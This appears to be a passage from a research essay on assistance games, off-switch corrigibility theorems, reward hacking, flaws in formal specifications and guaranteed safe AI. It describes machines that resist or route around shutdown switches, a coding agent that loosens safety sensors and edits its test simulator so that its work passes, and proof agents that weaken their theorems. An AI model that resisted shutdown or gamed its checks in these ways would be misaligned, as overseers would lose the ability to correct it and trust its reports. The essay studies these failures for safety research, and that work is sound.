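The simple theorem assumes that the user knows whether the action is good for her and answers accordingly, and that the machine knows this and gives some probability to being wrong. It also assumes that the game has only one round and that asking has no drawback. The essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes these conditions one at a time. CIRL is an older name for assistance games, and a system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Suppose there are 100 rounds, and Dana responds to the first proposal by telling the assistant to switch off. The assistant learns that this proposal was bad, but it could still make a better one in the remaining 99 rounds, so it does best by staying on and doing nothing for now. Giving Dana a third answer, "wait", repairs the result, since she can then reserve "off" for cases where no proposal would be good.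 If each question takes up some of her time, the best assistant will sometimes act without asking, because otherwise a household robot might ask permission before picking up each mug.

A perfectly rational user may also lack information that the machine has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version she has. Code for the new version would crash a computer running the old one. If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to switch it off whenever she has the old version, which also blocks code that would have worked. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without waiting for approval, even though the user makes no mistake given what she knows.

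The theorem does not specify who the "human" is. If the marketplace manager takes that role, *U* becomes the value of the purchase to the marketplace, including commission, and the same proof applies. The assistant would then defer reliably to the manager and have no reason to ask Dana anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a designer from the customer who uses the machine, but their designer tries to create value for the customer. The assistant's loyalty to the user depends on whose reward is chosen for the game.

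Treating both Dana and the marketplace as principals does not solve the problem either. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs after watching each of them choose. People then have a reason to exaggerate, because a misleading choice can lead the robot to favour what they want. The paper examines how far this incentive shrinks when a misleading choice leaves the person worse off in some way. Dana bears the consequences of her own choices, but an operator could perhaps describe its interests to the assistant however it liked, with almost no loss to itself.

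### Machines that are wrong or have stopped learning

Uncertainty protects the user only if the machine is uncertain about which action is best for her. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can defeat this protection. In Carey's game, a machine chooses between a safe course worth 1 and a risky course worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky course is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10 percent of cases, the machine's formula has a plus sign in place of the minus, so it calculates 2 or 54 and takes the risky course whatever the human recommends. It is still uncertain about *θ*, but neither value would change its choice. In 5 percent of cases, the machine has this error and *θ* is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected result. Even if she gained the maximum of 2 in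 all other cases, her expected result would be −0.6.

An off switch that the machine may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying would lose reward. If designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can order the safe course and shut the machine down if it disobeys, so the expected result is 0.9. But if the machine can reach its goal by a route where the switch is never available, the faulty version takes that route and the expected result is negative again.

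Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the machine a large reward for shutting down, but the machine then shuts down even when it works properly, so it produces nothing. The second gives the machine, on shutdown, a reward equal to what it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch lowers the machine's expected reward, but fails if avoiding the switch raises it even slightly, for instance because the machine can use the switch's parts for something else.

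Carey accepts that the off-switch theorem holds when the machine's reward function and starting probabilities are correct, but regards such theorems as "no substitute for a working shutdown button". A button is meant for when other safeguards have failed. Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people could verify rigorously. The verification of the seL4 microkernel suggests that such proofs are feasible for small pieces of critical code. The rest of the system would also need to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, which a proof about the module's code can't establish.

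A poor starting belief can have a similar effect without any bug. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. At one step, the first shape needs a block on the side, while the second can take its next block on the side or on top. The person wants the first shape and places a block on the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone, so it expects this move with certainty if she wants the first shape and with probability one half if she wants the second. If the robot's probability for the first shape was *b* before the move, it is *b*/(*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*) afterwards. When *b* is below one third, the result is below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing her block on top would not help her either.

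Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. They prove that for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning identifies the goal and gives an optimal pair of policies. Other researchers have questioned this approach because it may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still makes the robot more responsive to the person's moves.

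Another objection applies even to a machine without bugs. As the table shows, the incentive to defer shrinks as the machine learns. Eventually it may learn all it can and have no further use for the user's answers. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces this "problem of fully updated deference" to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which raised it against the work of Russell's group at Berkeley. A capable machine might also foresee that it will learn more and resist shutdown now to act on that knowledge later.

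Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in the off-switch paper. A machine with other sources of information may do better to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. Suppose Dana errs 10 percent of the time, so deferring to her is worth 6 − 1.4 = 4.6. If the assistant can work out from her old messages whether she would like the record player, with an error rate of 5 percent, then reading them and deciding for itself is worth 6 − 0.7 = 5.3, so it has no reason to let her switch it off first.

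Defenders of assistance games reply that this machine is doing what Dana would want. If its model of her is right and it has learned her preferences, then shutting it down would leave her worse off. In support, *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when a person is not perfectly rational, a machine that acts on her underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. On this view, the danger is a wrong model, and the solution is to include the correct model among those the machine considers.

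Critics answer that an off switch matters most when the model is wrong. If a machine initially gives no probability to Dana's real preferences, it will never learn them, however much it observes, and it may become very sure of something false. In the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, one participant argues that human irrationality does little harm if the machine knows exactly how people are irrational. Another thinks nobody can remove every error from a model of people unless they can fully simulate human minds. If that is right, the defenders' condition is coherent but nobody can fully meet it. Deference that comes from uncertainty then works best while the machine still has a lot to learn.

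### Writing deference into the objective

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards deference directly, so deference doesn't depend on the machine's uncertainty. The paper first proves an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single running total of reward and can tamper with that reward so that every later step yields more than twice the normal maximum. No single reward function can guarantee that such an agent will have all the features of corrigibility across a broad class of environments. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not interfere with the shutdown switch or press it itself, creates only successors that also respect the switch, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

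Nayebi's agent instead has five separate scores, in this order of priority:

1. **Deference:** +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every message it sends is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved, which discourages irreversible actions.
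5. **The task:** the ordinary usefulness of the result, within fixed limits.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that lower-priority scores can't outweigh higher-priority ones. Suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 7 for access to the switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for caution and 1 for the task, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without approval loses 20 points on deference. It could gain at most 19, with 12 from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task. It can't gain on access to the switch, because waiting already leaves the switch as it was. The agent therefore waits for approval, however useful the action looks.

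For a game with one decision, Nayebi proves that every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and pursues its task only after meeting these priorities. The proof doesn't assume that the user is rational or that the agent is uncertain, because the agent is rewarded for waiting whatever the user answers, which in effect builds the guarantee into the rewards. The agent must also ask before every action, so the household robot with the mugs would satisfy the theorem.

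An agent that always obeys can still serve its user badly. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, meaning that a corrigible agent can do harm on average and a beneficial one can fail to be corrigible. To show that the five scores also produce benefit, Nayebi adds two assumptions. The overseer must switch the agent off whenever its plan has a lower expected value than shutting down, and shutting down must not itself be harmful on average. The first assumption again requires a vigilant person with good judgement. If that overseer is the marketplace, the task score can measure benefit to the marketplace.

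Nayebi also allows for imperfect learning and planning, and bounds the probability that the agent breaks one of the rules. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem requires the learned score to be close to the true one on every possible history. This is a stricter condition, because a model with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a rare situation.

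For tasks with several steps, the theorem's conditions are much stricter than they look. They involve a discount factor *γ*, which is the weight the agent gives a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The safety margin for caution must exceed 2*Mγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *M* is the largest score the agent could get in one step. That margin is smaller than the weight on caution, and *M* is more than four times that weight, because three of the other weights are larger. So *γ* must be below 1/9, and the theorem covers only agents that give very little weight to rewards after the current step. With such a discount, the bound for a ten-step task multiplies the learning and planning errors by more than 400 million. The bound is zero for an agent with no errors, but it is almost uninformative for an agent with errors of a realistic size.

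Nayebi also considers an agent that an attacker has modified, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves if and only if a given computer program stops running, so a general test for misbehaviour would also solve the halting problem, which is known to be impossible. Nayebi shows that an efficient randomised check does exist for a fixed number of steps, though it gives no assurance about later steps. The agent's owner could let an auditor confirm the result of this check without revealing the model or its users' data.

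In the version presented at a January 2026 workshop, Nayebi adds a penalty for changing the agent's own values and says that in practice designers would hard-code those values. In the 2025 version, Nayebi suggests ways to approximate each score for current language models, such as checking statements against retrieved documents to estimate truthfulness. These estimates are proxies. The ones for truthfulness and caution cover chats of about 4,000 tokens, and Nayebi lists extending them to agents that work for hours as an open problem.

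### Training on assistance games

Until recently, researchers had solved only toy assistance games with about ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game based on Minecraft, in which a person builds a house from blocks and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A correct change to the building earns both players +1, and an incorrect one earns both −1.

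PPO, a standard learning method, failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on that prediction at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search procedure like the one in the Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Rewarding PPO only for the assistant's own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could increase its reward by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

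Each of these assistants needs a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of real players. The two that assumed people act almost optimally were the worst at predicting real actions. Working alone, they completed 96 and 97 percent of a house in five minutes, while real players completed 42 percent. The best results came from a model that combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. These findings are evidence that actual users don't behave like the rational user in the simple off-switch theorem, even in a block-building game where the goal is on the screen.

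Human participants built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and the expert 4.0. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

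Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that merely fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. But the assistant would be learning to satisfy the judge, whose verdict is a proxy for what a real user wants. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game to decide when a language-model agent should ask the user a question. The agent is given a model of the user and calculates what is best according to that model. To make the tests more realistic, the researchers made this model different from the simulated user the agent had to help.

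A guarantee can also cover the learning process. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives two efficient algorithms, one for the human and one for the assistant, to use when they play repeatedly. The benchmark is about 63 percent of the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. Over *T* rounds, the players fall short of this benchmark by an amount that grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But the guarantee requires the human to follow one of the algorithms, which Dana will not do when she chooses a record player.

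The off-switch theorem would not automatically apply to an assistant trained on Dana's choices, even if its model of her were perfect. The theorem assumes an agent that calculates the expected value of each option and picks the best. AssistanceZero's search approximates that calculation using a network's estimates, and the assistant did just as well in testing when the researchers turned the search off and let the trained network choose actions directly. The assistant is useful, but nobody has proved that it would defer whenever the ideal agent would. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Nayebi give designers reasons to prefer one objective over another, but to support P3 for a real product, someone would also have to show that the trained network behaves like the agent in the theorem.

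## Whether a written specification matches what users want

Experts have proved ordinary software correct against specifications that left out something the users needed, even though its requirements are far simpler than loyalty to a user. P1, the premise that the specification captures what serving users means, can therefore be false even when the people involved are careful.

### Errors in verified systems

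*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of its data on several servers so that the service survives if one fails. The researchers found the bugs by reading the code and testing it under simulated network and disk faults.

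| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required a server to carry out each request only once |
| Assumptions about the unverified code around the system | 11 | A server expected a single network read to return a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Most of the bugs bear on P2, the premise that the proof's assumptions hold. Nine of the 11 bugs in the middle row made servers crash or hang. Two of the three tool bugs could make the tools report an incorrect program as verified.

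The specification bug in IronFleet is the closest to P1. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and programs resend requests that appear lost, so a server has to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's server did so, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the check off by changing seven lines of code, and the altered server still passed verification. If a shopping assistant ran on such a server, Dana could order one record player and receive two. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the property part of the guarantee they had set out to prove, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, an example program tested a condition it had already checked one step earlier, so the test could never fail.

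Neither specification bug made the existing servers return wrong results. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no faults in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement, although such faults are common in unverified systems. The study covers only three research prototypes, so its proportions may not hold elsewhere.

### The debate now that proofs are cheap

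AI has since made proofs much cheaper, and in 2026 people began to argue over whether the specification is now the weak point.

Tolmach and Klaus see specifications and models as the new bottleneck. They mention a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving. Their company benefits from this argument, but academic measurements suggest the same.

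Keles argues that the parts of software closest to people are the hardest to specify, and compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say exactly what an engine should do, but no formula defines a good seat, which depends on taste and on what buyers ask for. Engineers can still prove particular properties of user-facing software, but Keles doubts that a single notion of correctness exists for it. Advice to Dana about record players is much more like the seat, because its quality also depends on what Dana wants.

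### How often AI-written specifications match the request

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems using Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. They give the example of a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A faulty specification might require only that the number occur at the returned position. If the program searched for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, this specification would accept the position of the last 20 as well as the first.

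The researchers ran each specification on the contests' official tests and on inputs contestants had devised to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed for 77.8 percent of the problems, while those from the other frontier models passed for 51 to 58 percent. A language model acting as judge missed 26 percent of the failures these tests caught.

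A verifier's approval does not reliably rule out such errors. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, studied 13,716 files in which a model had written both the specification and the proof. They gave the files that the verifier Verus accepted three further checks: whether the specification was trivial, whether it gave the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification. Only 42.3 percent of the accepted files passed all three. The share of correct specifications is probably higher, because Verus can fail to prove that two specifications are equivalent even when they are. The researchers also reviewed 61 reference specifications that looked suspicious and classed 36 as possibly defective.

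AI-written specifications can also copy a program's mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program met the requirement. For the 903 programs that were wrong, each model wrote a faithful specification only about a quarter of the time. In about 7 percent of all attempts, the wrong program passed verification against the model's specification. In 60 percent of those cases, the specification described what the program did instead of what was required. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, so the models could probably do better.

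AI systems can also silently correct the user. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems deliberately false mathematical statements to translate into Lean. One read "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). Kimina, a specialised translation model, declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 made silent corrections much less often than specialised ones. Experts found that *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs, handled 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A user who describes her wishes badly may therefore get a specification of something she never asked for, with no sign that anything changed.

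The newest models do considerably better, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2 percent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 percent of its translations as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the judges' rejections. When the researchers tested the later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.2 accepted 83 percent of each model's translations as faithful. It rejected 54 other well-formed translations, but a second review by AI models found real errors in only 4 of them. The researchers did not review the accepted translations, and both models' training data may have included the textbooks. Still, the error rate for clearly stated mathematics now looks small.

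In all these tests, somebody had already written down what the user wanted. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes theorem proving as an exceptional case in which the gap between the real goal and its proxy can disappear. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and the proof checker is sound, a proof that passes the check is exactly what the user wanted.

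Nobody knows how to write out the goal "drive safely and comfortably" in full. A natural proxy is to imitate human drivers, but many drivers roll through stop signs. Hazards are also rare, so a model can improve its average imitation score on wide, empty roads while becoming worse at avoiding collisions. Better translation into Lean would not help, because there is no complete statement to translate. A user's request for a good record player has the same problem.

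### Why a small omission can matter

How well a nearly complete specification serves users depends on how hard the system optimises. Suppose a shopping assistant's recommendations have a score *a* for affordability and a score *t* for the sellers' trustworthiness. Raising one lowers the other, so that *a* + *t* = 100. The user values the result at √*a* + √*t*, but the specified objective is to maximise *a* alone.

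| *a* | *t* | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

An assistant that starts at *a* = 10 and gradually increases the proxy makes the user better off until it reaches the even split. After that, each increase makes her worse off, by less than 0.001 from 50 to 51 but by 0.95 from 99 to 100. A proof that the assistant maximises *a* is still valid in the last row, where the user is worse off than in any other. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

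*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models the general case, in which a user cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources and the system's objective mentions only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes the user's total value arbitrarily low. In the example above, the user still has 10 at the end because *t* cannot fall below zero. Her losses could be much larger if the neglected attribute had no lower limit, as with debt.

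### When a proxy is safe to improve

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), ask when designers can improve a proxy without ever harming the true goal. Let *J*(*π*) be the expected true reward when the system follows policy *π*, and let *Ĵ*(*π*) be the expected proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if the system has two policies *π* and *π*′ such that

*Ĵ*(*π*′) > *Ĵ*(*π*) but *J*(*π*′) < *J*(*π*).

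A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy *π* to another policy *π*′ can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. The main theorem shows that when a system can follow any policy, including policies that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance.

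The condition is so strict because average reward depends on the size of the differences between options as well as on their order, so a safe proxy has to get the relative sizes right too. For example, three record players might be worth 3, 2 and 0 to Dana, while the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0, which puts them in the same order. If the assistant always buys the second one, the true reward is 2 and the proxy reward is 1. If it tosses a coin between the first and the third, both rewards average 1.5. Switching to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

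The theorem does not extend to systems with a finite set of policies. For any such set whose policies don't all behave alike, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. For example, if the assistant must always pick one record player outright, raising its score on the proxy above never leads to a worse choice for Dana. But designers would have to know a good deal about the true reward to recognise an unhackable proxy. Even a hackable proxy can lead to the best choice. An assistant that fully maximised the proxy above would buy the first record player, which is the best one for Dana. The theorem shows that a higher proxy score does not guarantee better service, but it does not show how often a higher score will do harm.

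### Objectives and catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for very capable systems the harm would be severe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software that runs a power grid. Its objective counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors detect danger and shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

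Their main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They assume that designers fix the objective in advance, and that the agent knows how its environment works and finds the policy with the best expected score. The result also relies on a contrast between two baselines. An agent that acts at random is too incompetent to do much damage, while a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world disastrously. If the outcome is to be acceptable on average, the objective must contain at least

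(1/*p*) × *D*(*v*, *b*)

bits of information about the true preferences. Here *p* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where this is most likely. The number *v* is the lowest acceptable value, and *b* is a little above the value expected from pursuing an arbitrary objective. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are.

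The factor 1/*p* arises because the designers don't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The agent will pursue whichever reachable outcome scores highest, so in each of many possible situations, the highest-scoring reachable outcome has to be a good one.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the inputs. With *v* = 0.5, *b* = 0.01 and *p* equal to one in a million, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractically large amount by treating an outcome as a record of everything the agent will observe. They suggest that specifying one safe record might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of them. Their estimate requires safe outcomes to be extremely rare among all possible ones, and they argue for this informally.

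The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. They argue that similar outcomes are about equally reachable, so the bound stays large. But if the groups are broad enough for a capable agent to reach one of them almost every time, *p* is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to *D* alone. Much therefore depends on how far a system can generalise from the preferences people have expressed.

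A third, more encouraging theorem shows that, under a mild condition, some objective combined with some limit on the agent's optimisation gives better results than acting without information, however little information designers can supply. As in the table of *a* and *t*, moderate optimisation can help even where strong optimisation does harm. Marklund and colleagues also note that the theorems may not describe current systems, which usually stop learning before release and do not explicitly optimise an objective while in use.

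### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

Perhaps a machine could supply the missing information by studying what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), show that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences unless one assumes something about how people make mistakes. Suppose Dana sees two record players and buys the one at the top of the list. At least two explanations fit:

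- She values the top one at 8 and the other at 5, and she chooses without bias.
- She values the top one at 5 and the other at 7, but being first on the list adds 4 to an item's appeal, so the top one seems worth 9.

An assistant that accepts the first explanation should buy Dana the record player she chose, and one that accepts the second should buy her the other. In this case, an experiment could show which explanation is right. If the marketplace reverses the list, Dana will choose the same record player as before if she is unbiased, but will again take whichever is on top if she is biased.

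But some explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible experiment. Suppose Dana values the two at −8 and −5 and always chooses what she likes least. She then behaves exactly like the unbiased Dana, whatever the marketplace shows her. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a suitable account of a person's biases can reconcile any behaviour with any preferences. They also show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. For instance, reversing both Dana's preferences and the way she chooses barely lengthens the description.

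People rule out the possibility that Dana always buys what she likes least because they already assume a good deal about what other people want and how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine needs such assumptions too, and that behavioural data cannot supply them. Asking Dana helps only if the machine is given an assumption about how her answers relate to her wishes, since answering a question is also behaviour. As with assistance games, P1 then depends on whether these assumptions are right.

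### What can narrow the gap

Designers can prove that a system obeys narrow limits instead of writing a full objective. In the example with *a* and *t*, adding the rule that *t* must be at least 25 makes the assistant choose *a* = 75 and *t* = 25, and the user gets 13.7 instead of 10. Designers can write that rule without knowing her value function. But a limit protects only the quantities it covers. Suppose she also values privacy, with a score *s*, so that her value is √*a* + √*t* + √*s* and the three scores add up to 100. An even split would give her 17.3. The assistant with the same rule still chooses *a* = 75 and *t* = 25, which leaves *s* at zero and gives her 13.7. Marklund and colleagues observe that designers can usually block any failure they have identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list.

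The system could also be uncertain about which specification is right. Suppose it gives equal probability to two candidates, √*a* and √*a* + √*t*, and maximises the expected value. It then chooses *a* = 80 and *t* = 20, which is worth 13.4 to a user who cares about both. If it gives the second candidate only a 10 percent chance, it chooses roughly *a* = 99 and *t* = 1, and she gets 10.9. If it does not include the second candidate at all, she gets 10. As in assistance games, uncertainty helps only if somebody has included a candidate close to what the user wants and given it enough probability.

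With interactive elicitation, designers do not have to fix the objective at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that users can do better if they can update the objective over time. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, receive feedback on what it does, and learn from its surroundings what people want, but they leave open whether this would prevent catastrophe. In the example, if the assistant begins at the even split and checks with the user after moving 10 points towards *a*, she has lost only 0.07 when she objects. But she can object only to losses that she notices. If untrustworthy sellers cause trouble a year later, the assistant may have reached *a* = 100 by then. A proof about the first objective also does not cover the revised one, so the theorem would have to be about the whole procedure for revising it.

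Reviewers can also test the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random parts of a program and checks whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may not require what those parts do. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to rediscover the missing rule about duplicates. *Intent Formalization* (2026) says that one well-chosen rule about a data structure can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions, leaving people much less to review.

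AI can do some of the reviewing. In *claimcheck* (2026), Amster, Baker and colleagues have one model translate a specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, and the translation showed that the specification removed the last. Averaged over faithful and faulty specifications, the method gave the right verdict 88 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the formal language. A single model that saw the specification and the requirement together was right 80 to 84 percent of the time. The two-model method still missed about 12 percent of the faulty Lean statements.

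Reviewers compare a specification with what people have already said they want, and they can disagree about whether the two match. When three experts judged the same translations for Zhang and colleagues, each pair agreed in 76 to 91 percent of cases, even though the subject was textbook mathematics. They would probably agree less often on whether a formula captures loyalty.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single objective with many specific requirements, each with its own test cases and passing threshold. Designers train the system on some requirements and test it on others it has not encountered. Once the system meets a requirement, a better score on it cannot make up for failing another, so smooth driving on empty roads would not offset collisions.

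They also calculate how much testing is enough. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, and a system's shortfall on a requirement is how far it falls below the threshold. Their simplest method uses 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test cases to estimate how much larger the average squared shortfall is on requirements in general than on the training ones, to within 0.1 and with 95 percent confidence. This statistical evidence about average performance is weaker than a proof that covers every case, but it helps show how well the system meets requirements outside a fixed specification, which a proof about that specification does not.

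The calculation holds only if the new requirements are a random sample from all those that matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open problem. If everyone who writes requirements for the shopping assistant overlooks hidden commissions, the assistant can pass all 3,506 tests and still steer Dana to the marketplace's partners.

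## Guarantees that rest on a model of the world

A specification usually concerns what happens in the world, and a proof can cover that only if it relies on assumptions about the world. P2 is the premise that those assumptions hold. It matters most to researchers who want mathematical guarantees for powerful AI, because the harms they hope to rule out, such as blackouts and epidemics, happen outside the computer.

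*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is an ambitious early proposal in which powerful computers would run only programs that carry a proof that they comply with agreed rules. Machines such as drones and DNA synthesisers would check a proof before each risky action. People could accept these proofs even from an AI they do not trust. The proposal depends on the strong claim that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems.

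The following year both men co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which grouped this and similar proposals under one name and described what they have in common.

### Specification, world model and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

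Suppose Omar lets a payments agent manage his bank account for 30 days. The account holds £2,000 and receives no income in that time. Bills come out automatically, and the agent can also make optional payments, such as paying off part of a loan early. The specification is that the balance must never fall below £500. The world model is that bills never exceed £40 a day and that nothing else leaves the account. Bills can then take at most 30 × £40 = £1,200. If the agent's own payments total *S*, the balance is always at least

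2,000 − 1,200 − *S*.

The agent therefore meets the specification in every case the model allows if it spends at most £300.

The proof covers every sequence of bills the model allows, such as £40 every day, or £3 one day and £31 the next. The model does not predict which sequence will occur. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same technique for people, because they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to interpret. The world model contains a set of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. A model that allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, is called a sound overapproximation.

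Suppose Omar's boiler breaks and the repair costs £900. If the agent has spent its £300 and the bills on the other 29 days come to £20 each, the account ends the month at £220. The proof is correct, but it applies only to months in which no day's bills exceed £40.

Some specifications need no world model. "Never pay out more than £300" concerns only the agent's outputs, so it can hold whatever happens to the boiler. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where the assumptions are hidden in the training data, to level 5, where no model is necessary because the specification holds in all possible worlds. Level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is one proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. They also rank specifications, from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything people might want, in all contexts). On this second scale, Omar's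 £500 floor is at level 3, a hand-written rule about one limited property.

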